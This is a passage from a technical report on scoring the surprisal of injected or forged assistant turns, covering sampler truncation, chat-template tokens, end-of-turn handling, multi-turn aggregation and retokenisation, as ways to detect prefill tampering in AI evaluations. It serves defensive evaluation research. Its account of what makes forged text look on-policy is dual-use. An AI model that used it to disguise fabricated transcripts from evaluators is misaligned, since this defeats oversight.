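| Another model's transcript | 60 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.35 |
| Own sample with one word replaced | 3 | 1.5% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| Greedy answer | 0 | 0% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Truncation does not affect the untruncated scores, so their results are the same as in the earlier sections. The count of excluded tokens is a stricter test. If the deployed model uses top-p at 0.95, it could not have written a text that contains even one excluded token, so the evaluator would flag every text except the greedy answer, including the model's own sample, which was drawn without truncation. A token right at the cutoff is weaker evidence, because rounding differences between programs can change whether it is permitted.

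Counting excluded tokens ignores how unlikely each one is, so the replaced word, at 14 nats, counts the same as a token at 4.5. Untruncated samples as long as the edited text average two excluded tokens, so its three are unremarkable. The handwritten line has three excluded tokens out of ten, which would happen in about one in 9,000 untruncated samples of that length.

A floor keeps the arithmetic finite, but its value is arbitrary. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* suggests −100 or −9999 for a token missing from the returned list. With −9999, the mean of the model's own sample would be about 100 nats. The higher the assigned surprisal, the closer the mean comes to a rescaled count of excluded tokens. A floor also makes the worst-token score uninformative, since at 20 nats per excluded token every text except the greedy answer scores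 exactly 20.

The most useful combination is probably the untruncated score with the count reported beside it. The score measures how unlikely the tokens are, and the count shows whether the deployed sampler could have produced them.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem when the sampler truncates the token distribution but the trainer scores tokens without truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes a fix in which the trainer reuses the sampler's record of which tokens it kept at each position. This doesn't work for injected text, which has no such record, and reconstructing the permitted tokens afterwards would again give excluded tokens a log-probability of negative infinity. The paper's experiments avoid the problem by sampling at temperature 1 with top-p and top-k switched off.

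The mismatch can greatly affect training. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), the model's entropy peaked at 1.40 and 1.68 nats in two runs with top-p at 0.95. With top-k at 20 as well, it rose to between 4.5 and 7.3 nats, equivalent to an even choice among roughly 90 to 1,500 tokens. These figures show the effect of repeated updates on a model, not the error in a single off-policy score.

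### Raw and adjusted log-probabilities

Inference engines can return log-probabilities from before or after these adjustments, and the numbers look alike. In 2026, vLLM returns raw values by default, from before temperature, penalties and truncation. Its setting --logprobs-mode has four options:

- raw_logprobs, the default
- processed_logprobs, which include temperature, top-k, top-p and other adjustments
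- raw_logits, the model's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities
- processed_logits, the same outputs after the adjustments

Figures from different versions may not match because the behaviour has changed. The older V0 engine returned adjusted values. Its successor, V1, could not do this directly at first, and Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) patched it to return the probabilities it sampled from. A user in the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* had written a similar workaround to export log-probabilities after temperature scaling. The user found that version 0.10.2 could also export them after truncation.

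In *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, a vLLM user asks how to score one fixed completion at two temperatures. The answer correctly says that the default log-probabilities don't depend on temperature, but it is out of date in calling temperature-adjusted values a future feature.

The adjusted modes may still not help with injected text, because vLLM's documentation describes them for sampled tokens, and injected text is part of the prompt. An evaluator can check by scoring the same text at T = 1 and T = 0.5 and seeing whether the results differ. Saving the full raw distributions and applying the formula afterwards is safer. It also takes less compute than repeated requests, because vLLM recomputes the whole prompt whenever a caller asks for prompt log-probabilities, even if the context is cached.

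### What a full probability would have to track

Temperature and truncation only partly determine which texts a system produces. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL, a training method that picks promising points in a model's attempt at a task and generates 4, 8 or 12 extra continuations from each. RAIL uses three combinations of temperature and top-p. The most exploratory has no truncation and a temperature of 1.6 on two benchmarks and 2.5 on two others. At a temperature of 2.5, a token with 1% probability whose only alternative has 99% is sampled 14% of the time.

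RAIL's training update nevertheless uses the model's ordinary probabilities. Zhang, Mao and colleagues call the method on-policy only "in the limited sense" that the current weights wrote the text and the trainer uses it immediately. They say that a full correction would have to track four things:

- temperature scaling
- top-p renormalisation
- the selection of points to branch from
- the decisions about branching

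They add that top-p sampling can exclude texts the original model could generate, and reweighting the samples would not recover those texts. They deliberately omit the correction, partly because ratios for whole sequences can vary too much to be useful.

Selection also matters for injected text. If an evaluator samples 100 replies at the deployment settings and injects the one closest to misconduct, that reply's tokens may have ordinary surprisals, since the model wrote them in that context. But the model would produce a reply that extreme only about once in 100 tries, and no temperature or top-p setting in the scorer accounts for that.

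### Temperature 1 or the deployment settings

Scoring at T = 1 without truncation keeps every surprisal finite and makes studies of the same model easier to compare, even if one sampled at T = 0.7 and another at T = 1. It also limits numerical error, which can double at T = 0.5. But users may never see text sampled from that distribution. For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the second has an unremarkable surprisal of 4.61 nats at T = 1, but a deployment with top-p at 0.95 would never produce it.

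Scoring at the deployment settings is more faithful to the model's behaviour, but a model may have no single deployment setting. Developers can often choose the temperature for each request, and a company may not publish the temperature its own app uses. We can also infer little about the same model at T = 1 from a score at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9.

An evaluator can avoid much of this conflict by drawing the baseline samples at the deployment settings, then ranking them and the injected text by their scores at T = 1. The ranking keeps its false-positive rate as long as every text is scored the same way. In the 90/10 example, samples drawn at T = 0.5 average 26 nats with a standard deviation of 3.4. A text sampled at T = 1 that scores 65 nats is again about 11 standard deviations above the baseline average.

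The earlier guarantee for worst-token surprisal still holds despite this mismatch, provided the deployment temperature is 1 or lower, because lower temperatures and truncation only move probability away from the least likely tokens. The guarantee for the log-ratio to a reference model doesn't hold, because it requires the exact probabilities that the software sampled from. Raw scores still rank the invoice number above the 1% token, so they can miss a small departure that deployment scoring would catch. Counting the tokens that the deployed sampler excludes would also catch it.

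## Role markers, end-of-turn tokens and other formatting

Before a chat model reads a conversation, software adds role tokens from the model's chat template to mark who is speaking and where each turn begins or ends. An evaluator has to decide whether to include these tokens in *S*, the list of tokens to count. For a short text, that choice alone can change the mean surprisal by a third.

### One short conversation, token by token

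Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training models to use tools, prints the token numbers for a two-message conversation in the format of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. The user asks "What's 2+2?" and the model answers "4." The template produces 40 tokens:

| Tokens, in order | Number | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Opening marker, "system", newline | 3 | Template |
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | 16 | Template |
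| Closing marker, newline | 2 | Template |
| Opening marker, "user", newline | 3 | Template |
| "What", "'s", space, "2", "+", "2", "?" | 7 | User |
| Closing marker, newline | 2 | Template |
| Opening marker, "assistant", newline | 3 | Template |
| "4", "." | 2 | Model |
| Closing marker | 1 | Model |
| Newline | 1 | Template |

The model generated only three of the 40 tokens: the digit, the full stop and the closing marker, which signals the software to stop. The template added the final newline afterwards, although it looks like part of the same turn. The template also supplied the system message, because the caller hadn't provided one.

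In OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use, the software inserts only the start of the first assistant message. The model writes the rest, including a channel name that separates reasoning from the final answer, and the header of any further message in the same reply. In the guide's tokenised 2 + 2 example, 10 of the model's 36 output tokens are formatting.

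### Which tokens to count

| Kind of token | Usual source | Count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text, reasoning and tool calls | Model | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | Model | Yes, if the turn is complete |
| Thinking tags and channel names | Model or template | Only where the model would generate them |
| Markers that open a turn | Template | No |
| User messages | User | No |
| Tool output and its wrapping | Tool and template | No |

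The model generates every token of a tool call. In Hugging Face's example, a call to a calculator takes 21 tokens, including the markers at either end. The calculator's reply takes 18 tokens, but only one of them is the result, "4". The other 17 are formatting, including a header that puts the tool's output under the user role.

Evaluators have to check thinking tags model by model. A reasoning model normally opens and closes its own reasoning, so those tags are part of its output. But Qwen3's template can insert an empty thinking block that the model never wrote, and an evaluator can put a tag where the model would not. For closed models that don't accept prefilled reasoning, Wang and colleagues instead opened a thinking block in the visible reply, which they acknowledge isn't equivalent to the model's hidden reasoning.

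The probability of a user's message may help predict whether a model will handle the request, but including it inflates an off-policy score. *CodeGen* (2022), which introduced a family of models that write programs over several turns, computed the perplexity of the human-written prompts. For a 6.1-billion-parameter model trained mainly on natural language, the average was 2.78 on problems the model solved and 3.65 on those it didn't. In an off-policy score, if a user's 40-token message averages 3 nats per token, counting it with the model's own 200-token sample raises the mean from 0.30 to 0.75.

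Tokens left out of *S* should stay in the context. *Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's open Gemma models, warns that input without the models' usual formatting is out-of-distribution and will probably lead to worse output. For a conversation, the evaluator can therefore keep the full template, instead of sending raw text as UK AISI advises, and skip the markers when adding up the surprisals.

The system message matters for the same reason. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took text that a model had written in character and scored it under two system prompts, the one that had set the character and a generic "You are a helpful assistant". The generic prompt gave much higher surprisal on the opening tokens, and the gap in the running average shrank over the next several dozen. Suppose the wrong system message adds a total of 5 nats over the first ten tokens of a genuine text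 whose mean surprisal would otherwise be 0.30 nats per token. The mean would rise to 0.80 for a 10-token opening but only to 0.325 for a 200-token answer. A default system message that the evaluator didn't notice therefore distorts the scores of short prefills most.

### What fine-tuning trains

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens that count towards the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Developers usually count only the assistant's tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open training datasets, computes the loss on tokens after the assistant marker and before the next user marker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this completion-only masking. It argues that the model should learn to answer questions, and that training on the prompts can make the model memorise them.

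*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes replacing the usual loss weights of 0 for prompts and 1 for responses with adjustable ones. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) trains on the user's instructions too, but not on the template's markers. The end-of-turn token is often treated differently from other markers. An example in PyTorch's *torchrl.data.llm.add chat template* labels the assistant's text and its end token as generated, but not the user's markers.

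This kind of training directly teaches a chat model to end its own turns, but not to predict user messages or the markers around them. Its probabilities for those tokens come from pretraining and from side effects of training on replies. The markers may still have very high probabilities because they follow a fixed pattern that the model can copy from earlier in the conversation.

The evidence on these probabilities is indirect. *Magpie* (2024) gives models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct only the markers that come before a user's first message. The models then generate user queries good enough to serve as training data, so a model can predict reasonably well how conversations start.

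The model may be much worse at predicting how users respond. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the software always picked the most likely token, most models produced almost no genuine follow-ups, and many repeated the original question. At temperature 1, the rate of genuine follow-ups on school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 22% for Qwen3.5-27B, while gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1%. An ordinary reply from a real user would probably have high surprisal under such models. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) also found higher entropy on user turns than on assistant turns in *From Simulation to Enaction*, the source of the entropy results described earlier, although a different model had written the user turns.

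None of these studies measures the surprisal of the markers. An evaluator can get it from the same forward pass that scores the rest of the text, and should check it before assuming that a marker has a probability close to 1.

### The effect on the handwritten line

The handwritten line has 10 tokens and a summed surprisal of 20 nats. Suppose the template puts five markers around it, each of which the model predicts almost perfectly, and that the model gives the end-of-turn token a surprisal of 7 nats because it would normally have written more:

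| Tokens counted | Number | Sum (nats) | Mean (nats) | Worst token (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text only | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Text and five markers | 15 | 20 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Text and end token | 11 | 27 | 2.45 | 7 |
| Text, markers and end token | 16 | 27 | 1.69 | 7 |

The markers don't change the sum or the maximum, but they lower the mean by a third. The end token raises all three scores. The line's maximum surprisal then exceeds the 6 nats of the model's own sample, so the two texts swap places when ranked by maximum.

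The standardised excess, *z*, is less sensitive to markers. A near-certain token has almost no surprisal, entropy or variance, so *z* stays at 2.6 with or without the five markers. But if the entropy at the end token's position is 1 nat and the variance is 1.5, the end token raises the total excess from 10 to 16 nats and *z* from 2.6 to 3.9.

A few markers barely affect the score of a longer text. Five of them lower the mean of the model's 200-token sample from 0.300 to 0.293. In agent transcripts, however, the markers recur at every step, and a turn may contain only a few words between them.

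### Completed turns and unfinished prefills

To produce a completed turn, the model must write the text and then stop. *Priced Guidance* (2026) states the consequence for any model that stops at an end token: the probability of the complete string includes that token's probability. In terms of surprisal,

summed surprisal of a completed turn = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ + s_end

Without s_end, the score can't detect that a text stops too early. If a user asks for a detailed plan and the forged reply is "Sure, I can do that.", it may be that every word is likely and only the ending is unusual.

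Texts that run on too long raise the score even without s_end. If the model gives the end token a probability of 60% at some position but the injected text continues, the next token has a probability of at most 40%, so its surprisal is at least 0.92 nats.

A prefill has no end token, because the model is supposed to continue the turn. Two of Wang and colleagues' three kinds of tampering insert text that breaks off mid-sentence, and one of these supplies roughly the first 25 words of an answer. The third fabricates a whole past turn, followed by another user message, so it is the only one with an end token to score.

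A chat template can wrongly add an end-of-turn token to a message the model is meant to continue. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting, `continue_final_message`, that removes the end tokens so the model can continue the message. In its example, the reply opens a JSON object and breaks off just after a quotation mark. Without the setting, the template would close the turn there. An end token at that point would be extremely improbable, so a worst-token score would flag the prefill because of the template, not the text. The model's reaction would also change, because it would be starting a new turn after an unfinished one.

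The baseline samples need the same treatment as the injected text. Samples cut to the length of a prefill have no end-of-turn token, and neither does an answer that hits a length limit. For a completed turn, the evaluator can let the samples end naturally and score the end-of-turn token in each. The samples will then vary in length, so the aggregator has to account for length instead of using a plain sum.

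### Conversations with several turns

A fabricated conversation may contain many assistant turns. To reduce them to one number, the evaluator can pool the tokens of all the turns, average the per-turn means, or report the highest per-turn mean.

*CodeGen* pools the prompt tokens from all turns into one average. It conditions each prompt on everything before it, including the code the model has written, then sums the log-probabilities and divides by the total number of prompt tokens. *ERGO* (2025), a method for deciding when to reset a long conversation, instead averages the model's entropy over each turn and tracks the change from one turn to the next.

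The choice matters most when turns differ in length. Here are two invented conversations in which every genuine turn averages exactly 0.30 nats:

| Assistant turns | Pooled mean | Average of turn means | Highest turn mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three genuine turns of 200 tokens, plus the handwritten line | 0.33 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| Nineteen genuine turns of 10 tokens, plus the other model's 2,000-token transcript | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

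Pooling the tokens nearly hides the short forged turn, because it supplies only 10 of the 610 tokens. Averaging by turn nearly hides the long forged turn, because it counts as only one turn in twenty even though it contains over 90% of the tokens.

Taking the worst turn doesn't reliably solve both problems, because genuine short turns vary a lot. Under the crude model used earlier for short samples, about 19% of genuine 10-token turns would average above 0.50 nats. Among nineteen such turns, at least one almost certainly would, and the evaluator would pick a genuine turn instead of the forged one.

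*CIG* (2026), which measures how much new information people contribute to group discussions, addresses a similar problem. It calculates each utterance's mean surprisal, excluding special tokens, and divides it by the average for utterances of the same length. This corrects for differences in average surprisal between short and long utterances, but not for the wider spread among short ones.

It is better to measure how many standard deviations each turn is from the average for genuine turns of its length, and then take the largest value. The handwritten line is 7.6 standard deviations above average and the long transcript is 12.6 above, so both stand out. As with sliding windows, the threshold still has to rise with the number of turns.

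### Formatting faults that readers don't notice

Evaluators often store a transcript as a list of messages and reapply the chat template each time they use it. *No Token Left Behind* (LMSYS, 2026) explains how this can change what the model wrote. It focuses on reinforcement learning, where the trainer should score exactly the tokens the model sampled, but the same changes can make a genuine transcript look off-policy to an evaluator.

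Tool calls are one source of formatting differences. In LMSYS's example, the model writes a call as compact JSON, beginning {"name":"bash". The software parses the call, stores it as structured data, and later writes it out again with a space after every colon and comma. The four extra spaces don't change the call's meaning, but if the model writes the compact form 99% of the time, the first extra space has a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats. Later ones should be less surprising, because the model can copy the new style from its context.

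Templates can also trim whitespace, or add and remove newlines around thinking tags. (Even when the text survives unchanged, encoding it again can split it into different tokens.)

The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 make a larger change by removing the assistant's reasoning from before the last user message. Some agent software sends terminal output as user messages, so each command result causes the template to remove the reasoning before it. Suppose a model works out a three-digit answer and gives it a probability of 99% after its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the probability might fall to 5%, which would raise the answer's surprisal from 0.01 to 3.0 nats.

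The gpt-oss models have a similar rule. Once the model has given a final answer, OpenAI instructs developers to drop the reasoning from earlier turns and to replace the token that ended the answer with one that marks the end of a stored message. A past turn that the model wrote itself therefore contains two tokens that it would probably not have generated in those places: the name of the final channel, with no reasoning before it, and the replacement end token. If each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, together they would add 13.8 nats of surprisal to the turn.

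vLLM and OpenAI's own library apply this rule differently. According to vLLM's *harmony utils*, OpenAI's library removes the reasoning only if the last assistant message is a final answer. vLLM looks for the last final answer anywhere in the conversation and removes the reasoning before it.

In these cases, a realistic context can still get a high off-policy score. In ordinary use, a gpt-oss model reads past turns without their reasoning, so a forged past turn without reasoning is realistic even if its tokens have low log-probabilities. Restoring the reasoning would lower the score but make the context less like deployment.

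To control for surprisal caused by formatting, the evaluator can put the baseline samples through the same process as the forged turns. The model writes complete turns, including its reasoning, and the software stores them and renders them as history. The evaluator then scores both sets of turns, so the formatting affects both. This works only for changes that also happen in deployment. If the evaluator's own software introduces a fault, the baseline samples will have it too, and the comparison will hide it.

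Checking the token sequence directly can find such faults. LMSYS's training software splits the recorded tokens and a fresh rendering at the message markers, checks that the markers match, and compares the text between them. It accepts differences in assistant text as unavoidable but reports any difference in the markers or in non-assistant text as a bug. Hugging Face has a narrower test of whether adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Of 19 model families, 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because its empty thinking block disappears once the turn is no longer the last one, which a one-line change to the template fixes. A template that passes this test may still drop reasoning when a user message arrives.

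GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, needs a different repair because it ends its turn by generating the role marker for the next message, either user or tool. If the software then inserts a message with the other role, LMSYS's program overwrites the marker and excludes that position from training. An evaluator should also exclude it from the score, because the model didn't generate the token that now appears in the transcript.

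### Hidden tags in reloaded transcripts

Wang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own experiments. They generated transcripts with several models, reloaded them in Inspect, and asked a model whether it had written the assistant's turns.

When GPT-5.2 replied through one of OpenAI's interfaces, Inspect logged the message identifier that OpenAI's server had assigned. If Inspect later sent the reloaded conversation through a route that accepts only plain text, it encoded the identifier as a string of letters and digits and appended it, inside a pair of tags, to the assistant's turn. The model being tested received the tagged string, but Inspect's transcript viewer did not show it, so a person could see it only in the raw request.

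Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as its reason for disowning a turn. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate (apparently the share of transcripts it disowned) was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. With about 100 transcripts in each group, that difference is more than four standard errors. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without. That difference is four transcripts out of 47 and could easily be chance. On a third dataset, the rate barely changed.

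An off-policy score would be very sensitive to such a tag if the evaluator scored the text that the model received. Suppose the identifier includes 48 random hexadecimal digits. On average, no model can predict them better than by guessing among 16 options, so together they add at least 48 × ln 16 = 133 nats on average. That is more than twice the total for the model's own 200-token sample. The tokens with the lowest log-probabilities would also show where the tag is. If the evaluator scored the transcript as it appears in the viewer, the score would miss the fault completely. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests.

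### What to state alongside a score

The handwritten line has four different means in the table above, from 1.33 to 2.45 nats, and all four are correct. A published score must therefore include enough detail for others to select the same tokens.

A note accompanying the score should give the exact template, including its version and the system message it produced, as well as which tokens the evaluator counted, how they treated end tokens, and how they combined the turns. A model's name isn't enough to identify the template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives Llama as an example of a model with no special tokens before the assistant's reply, whereas the Llama 3 template that *Magpie* describes has several. For the handwritten line scored as a completed turn, a sufficient note might read: "Qwen2.5 template as released with the weights, default system message; assistant text and end-of-turn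 token scored, all other markers and the final newline excluded; one turn, mean of 11 tokens."

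## The same text split into different tokens

Almost any string can be split into many different token sequences, and a model assigns each its own probability. The scores so far use only one of these sequences. An evaluator who has only the text must choose which one to score, and may not choose the one the model sampled.

### One word, many token sequences

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). The tokeniser starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that ranks highest in a fixed list of merges, until no merge applies. A given string always produces the same result, called its canonical tokenisation.

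Llama 2's tokeniser splits the word "Tokens" into Tok|ens. Its vocabulary also contains "en" and "s", so Tok|en|s spells the same word. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 ways to spell "Tokens" with this vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to spell its own abstract. The canonical sequence, which is the one the tokeniser produces, is sometimes odd. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into T|hing, although "Th" and "ing" are both tokens (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

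Developers usually train models on canonical sequences only, but a model can still sample others because every token has a nonzero probability at every position. After "Tok", for example, it can pick "en" and then "s". *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proves that with BPE and two other common types of tokeniser, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow. Long samples are therefore more likely to be non-canonical than short ones. If a model made one non-canonical split per 1,000 tokens on average, about 18% of its 200-token samples and 86% of its 2,000-token samples would contain at least one.

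### Three probabilities for one text

"The probability of the text" can mean three things:

- the probability of the tokens that the evaluator actually feeds to the model
- the probability of the canonical sequence
- the probability of the string, which is the sum over every token sequence that spells it

Suppose a word can be split into tokens in only two ways. The canonical split has a probability of 0.010 (a surprisal of 4.61 nats), and the other has a probability of 0.002 (6.21 nats). The string's probability is the sum of the two, 0.012, so its surprisal is 4.42 nats. A string's surprisal can never be higher than that of any one of its token sequences, because the sum includes them all.

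Readers of an off-policy score normally don't care how the model split the words, so the sum over all sequences is the most faithful of the three. But it is impractical to compute exactly, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the text's length. Each token's probability also depends on all the tokens before it, so when two sequences reach the same character, the rest of the calculation has to be done separately for each. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. Even finding the single most likely sequence is NP-hard.

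Importance sampling estimates the sum from a few sequences. The evaluator draws *K* sequences that all spell the text, using some proposal distribution *Q*, and averages the ratio of each sequence's probability under the model to its probability under *Q*:

P(text) ≈ (1/K) × (sum of P(vₖ) / Q(vₖ) for k = 1 to K)

In the two-spelling example, suppose 80% of draws from *Q* are the canonical sequence. Those draws give 0.010/0.8 = 0.0125 and the others give 0.002/0.2 = 0.010. The average over many draws approaches 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.012, the correct sum. The evaluator needs fewer draws when *Q* is closer to the model's relative probabilities for the spellings.

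### How much the canonical sequence leaves out

For ordinary text, the canonical sequence has nearly all of the string's probability. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 (126 million parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion) on news, tweets, speeches, code and Wikipedia sentences in several languages. They sampled 30 token sequences for each text, building each one roughly word by word. At each word, they scored up to 128 possible splits with the model and picked one in proportion to its probability.

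They report that summing lowered surprisal by no more than 0.5% in most cases. In their table, half of the 16 model-dataset combinations are below that figure, and the highest is 1.99%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. BLOOM's gap was 0.10% on French and 1.31% on Basque. For the model's own 60-nat sample, a 0.5% gap would be 0.3 nats and a 2% gap would be 1.2 nats. Both are negligible compared with the standard deviation of 10 nats among genuine samples of that length.

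But the gap is concentrated in a few words. With GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the sampling procedure gave the canonical split a probability above 99.9% for 90% of words, but below 50% for 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". Geh and colleagues found a more extreme case in "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical split Hyp|nop|atu|rist had only 0.0004 of the string's probability and Hyp|no|patu|rist had 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical tokens would overstate the word's surprisal by 7.8 nats, which is enough to matter for a worst-token score if most of it falls on one token.

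Odd formatting can have the same effect. Vieira and colleagues cite a short biography from the WikiText benchmark, which puts spaces around punctuation and writes hyphens as "@-@". Under GPT-2, the canonical sequence had 2.7% of the total probability of the sequences they enumerated, so its surprisal was about 3.6 nats too high.

Geh and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mamba-130M. Their estimates of the sum were usually very close to the canonical probability, but the small remainder still contained useful information. When they combined canonical and non-canonical sequences to choose among answers, the models did better on question-answering benchmarks.

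Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, got weaker results from the non-canonical sequences alone. They tested two Llama 2 and three Gemma 3 models on three question sets, and canonical scoring was the most accurate in 12 of the 15 combinations. On one set of science questions, Gemma3-27B got 93.4% right with canonical scoring and 81.1% with the best non-canonical estimate. The non-canonical remainder therefore carries a signal, but usually a poorer one. An off-policy score depends on the amount of probability, so a very small remainder barely changes it, even if that remainder helps to pick the right answer.

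Pohl and colleagues also found that importance sampling often underestimates the true sum. Their alternative first lists every sequence that differs from the canonical one by a single split token, then adds other short sequences at random without repeats. The model only has to score these sequences, not generate them, which made the method up to 36 times faster. Because no sequence appears twice, their total probability is a lower bound on the true sum. Importance sampling with the same number of samples fell below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases. An estimator can be right on average and still usually be too low if a few large overestimates offset many small underestimates. These comparisons left out the canonical sequence, though. An evaluator can add its probability exactly, which removes most of the error for ordinary text.

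### Models that can't write non-canonical text

Vieira and colleagues instead remove non-canonical sequences from the model's distribution, in two ways that don't require retraining. The global method divides the probability of each canonical sequence by *Z*, the chance that a sample from the model is canonical, and gives every other sequence a probability of zero. The local method blocks any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the rest, much as top-p sampling does with unlikely tokens.

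They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the global method lowered the average surprisal of newspaper sentences from 161.5 to 160.1 bits, or about 1 nat. This implies that *Z* is about 0.38, so most of the texts this model generates without a prompt contain at least one odd split. The gap for a typical text can still be tiny, because small chances of an odd split at each token add up.

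The global method subtracts the same −ln *Z* from the summed surprisal of every canonical text in a given context, so it would shift an evaluator's threshold but not the ranking of complete texts. The local method subtracts different amounts from different texts, so it could change their order, but the changes in these experiments were small.

### Instruction-tuned models

Chatzi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on instruction-following models. They gave models 100 prompts for each of three tasks (translation, spell checking and rephrasing) and sampled 100 answers to each prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the same German translation once with 26 tokens and once with 28, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

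On those tasks and a set of mathematics problems, all in German, 5% to 29% of the Qwen model's outputs were non-canonical, as were 6% to 22% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's. GPT and Claude models also produced identical German strings with different token counts. Gemini did not, and fewer than 1% of its outputs were non-canonical.

Non-canonical splits tend to recur within a text. When GPT-4o mini split a German word in a non-canonical way, it used the same split for all later occurrences in 88% of cases. Chatzi and colleagues avoid such splits by blocking non-canonical tokens during sampling, as in the local method, with little or no loss of quality. An evaluator who samples baseline texts this way can save only the text and still recover the original tokens, but the samples come from a slightly different distribution than the deployed model's.

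Models can usually read text in non-canonical tokens, but they may take it for misspelt text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored above 90% when asked to repeat a word given in non-canonical tokens. But when shown a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word in non-canonical tokens, they did no better than chance at picking the misspelt one. An evaluator who builds injected text from hand-picked tokens could therefore make correctly spelt text look misspelt to the model. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) adds that robustness depends on the language.

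### Transcripts saved as text

When an evaluator scores a transcript saved as text, the tokeniser encodes it again and returns the canonical sequence, whatever the model sampled. The developers behind vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describe a model that writes "HAVING" as H|AVING, which the tokeniser later encodes as HAV|ING. (They also count reformatted tool calls and mismatched chat templates as drift, but these usually change the text itself.)

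Suppose the model's own 200-token sample contains a word that the model wrote as two tokens with a combined surprisal of 1.5 nats. The canonical form is a single token with a surprisal of 9 nats. If the other surprisals stay fixed, re-encoding changes the scores as follows:

| Score | Sampled tokens | Re-encoded text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of tokens | 200 | 199 |
| Summed surprisal (nats) | 60 | 67.5 |
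| Mean surprisal (nats) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Worst-token surprisal (nats) | 6 | 9 |

The sum rises by only three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the mean is still well below the 0.45 threshold. The maximum changes most. It reaches 9 nats, above the 8.7 that only 1% of genuine 200-token samples reach, so a worst-token test would flag text the model wrote itself. Dividing by the number of bytes would keep the divisor the same but would not remove the extra 7.5 nats. Summing the probabilities of both tokenizations would remove them, because the sampled tokenization has almost all of the string's probability.

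Re-encoding can also make a text look more natural. If the canonical split has 99% of a word's probability, the model will use another split about 1 time in 100. Re-encoding replaces that rare split with the canonical one, which lowers the surprisal by at least 4.6 nats. In the worked example, re-encoding is harmful because the model favours a split that the tokeniser never produces.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding an answer changes its tokens. They sampled eight answers to each of 256 prompts from four models in three settings: three-digit addition, and school mathematics problems with and without the chat template. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on the mathematics problems, the tokens changed in 4.1% of answers without the template and 5.2% with it. The rate was at most 0.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B on addition,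 and for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in all three settings.

Even there, at most 8 in every 10,000 tokens differed. In 201 of the 274 places where the sequences differed, the tokeniser merged tokens that the model had written separately, as in the worked example. In another 65 it moved a boundary, as in "HAVING", and in the other 8 it split a token.

Re-encoding has little effect on false positives for English text from most of these models. Even if every changed answer crossed the worst-token threshold, a 1% false-positive rate would rise to at most about 1.4% for most of them and about 6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. German is riskier, since up to 29% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outputs contained an odd split. As with formatting changes, an evaluator who has only text can re-encode the baseline samples the same way.

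Retokenisation also matters in reinforcement learning, because the ratio ρ can't correct for a trainer that scores different tokens from the ones the model sampled. Dong and Qin deliberately split about one token in 25 and found that this changed a training update 0.56 times as much as switching to a different batch did. In a separate comparison with a tenth of the tokens split, the models trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. Their average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true advantage could be zero. Both experiments split far more tokens than re-encoding changed in the samples.

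### Where a prefill ends

The evaluator encodes a prefill by itself, which forces a token to end where the prefill ends. If the tokeniser would normally have used one token across that point, the forced break distorts the probabilities on both sides of it.

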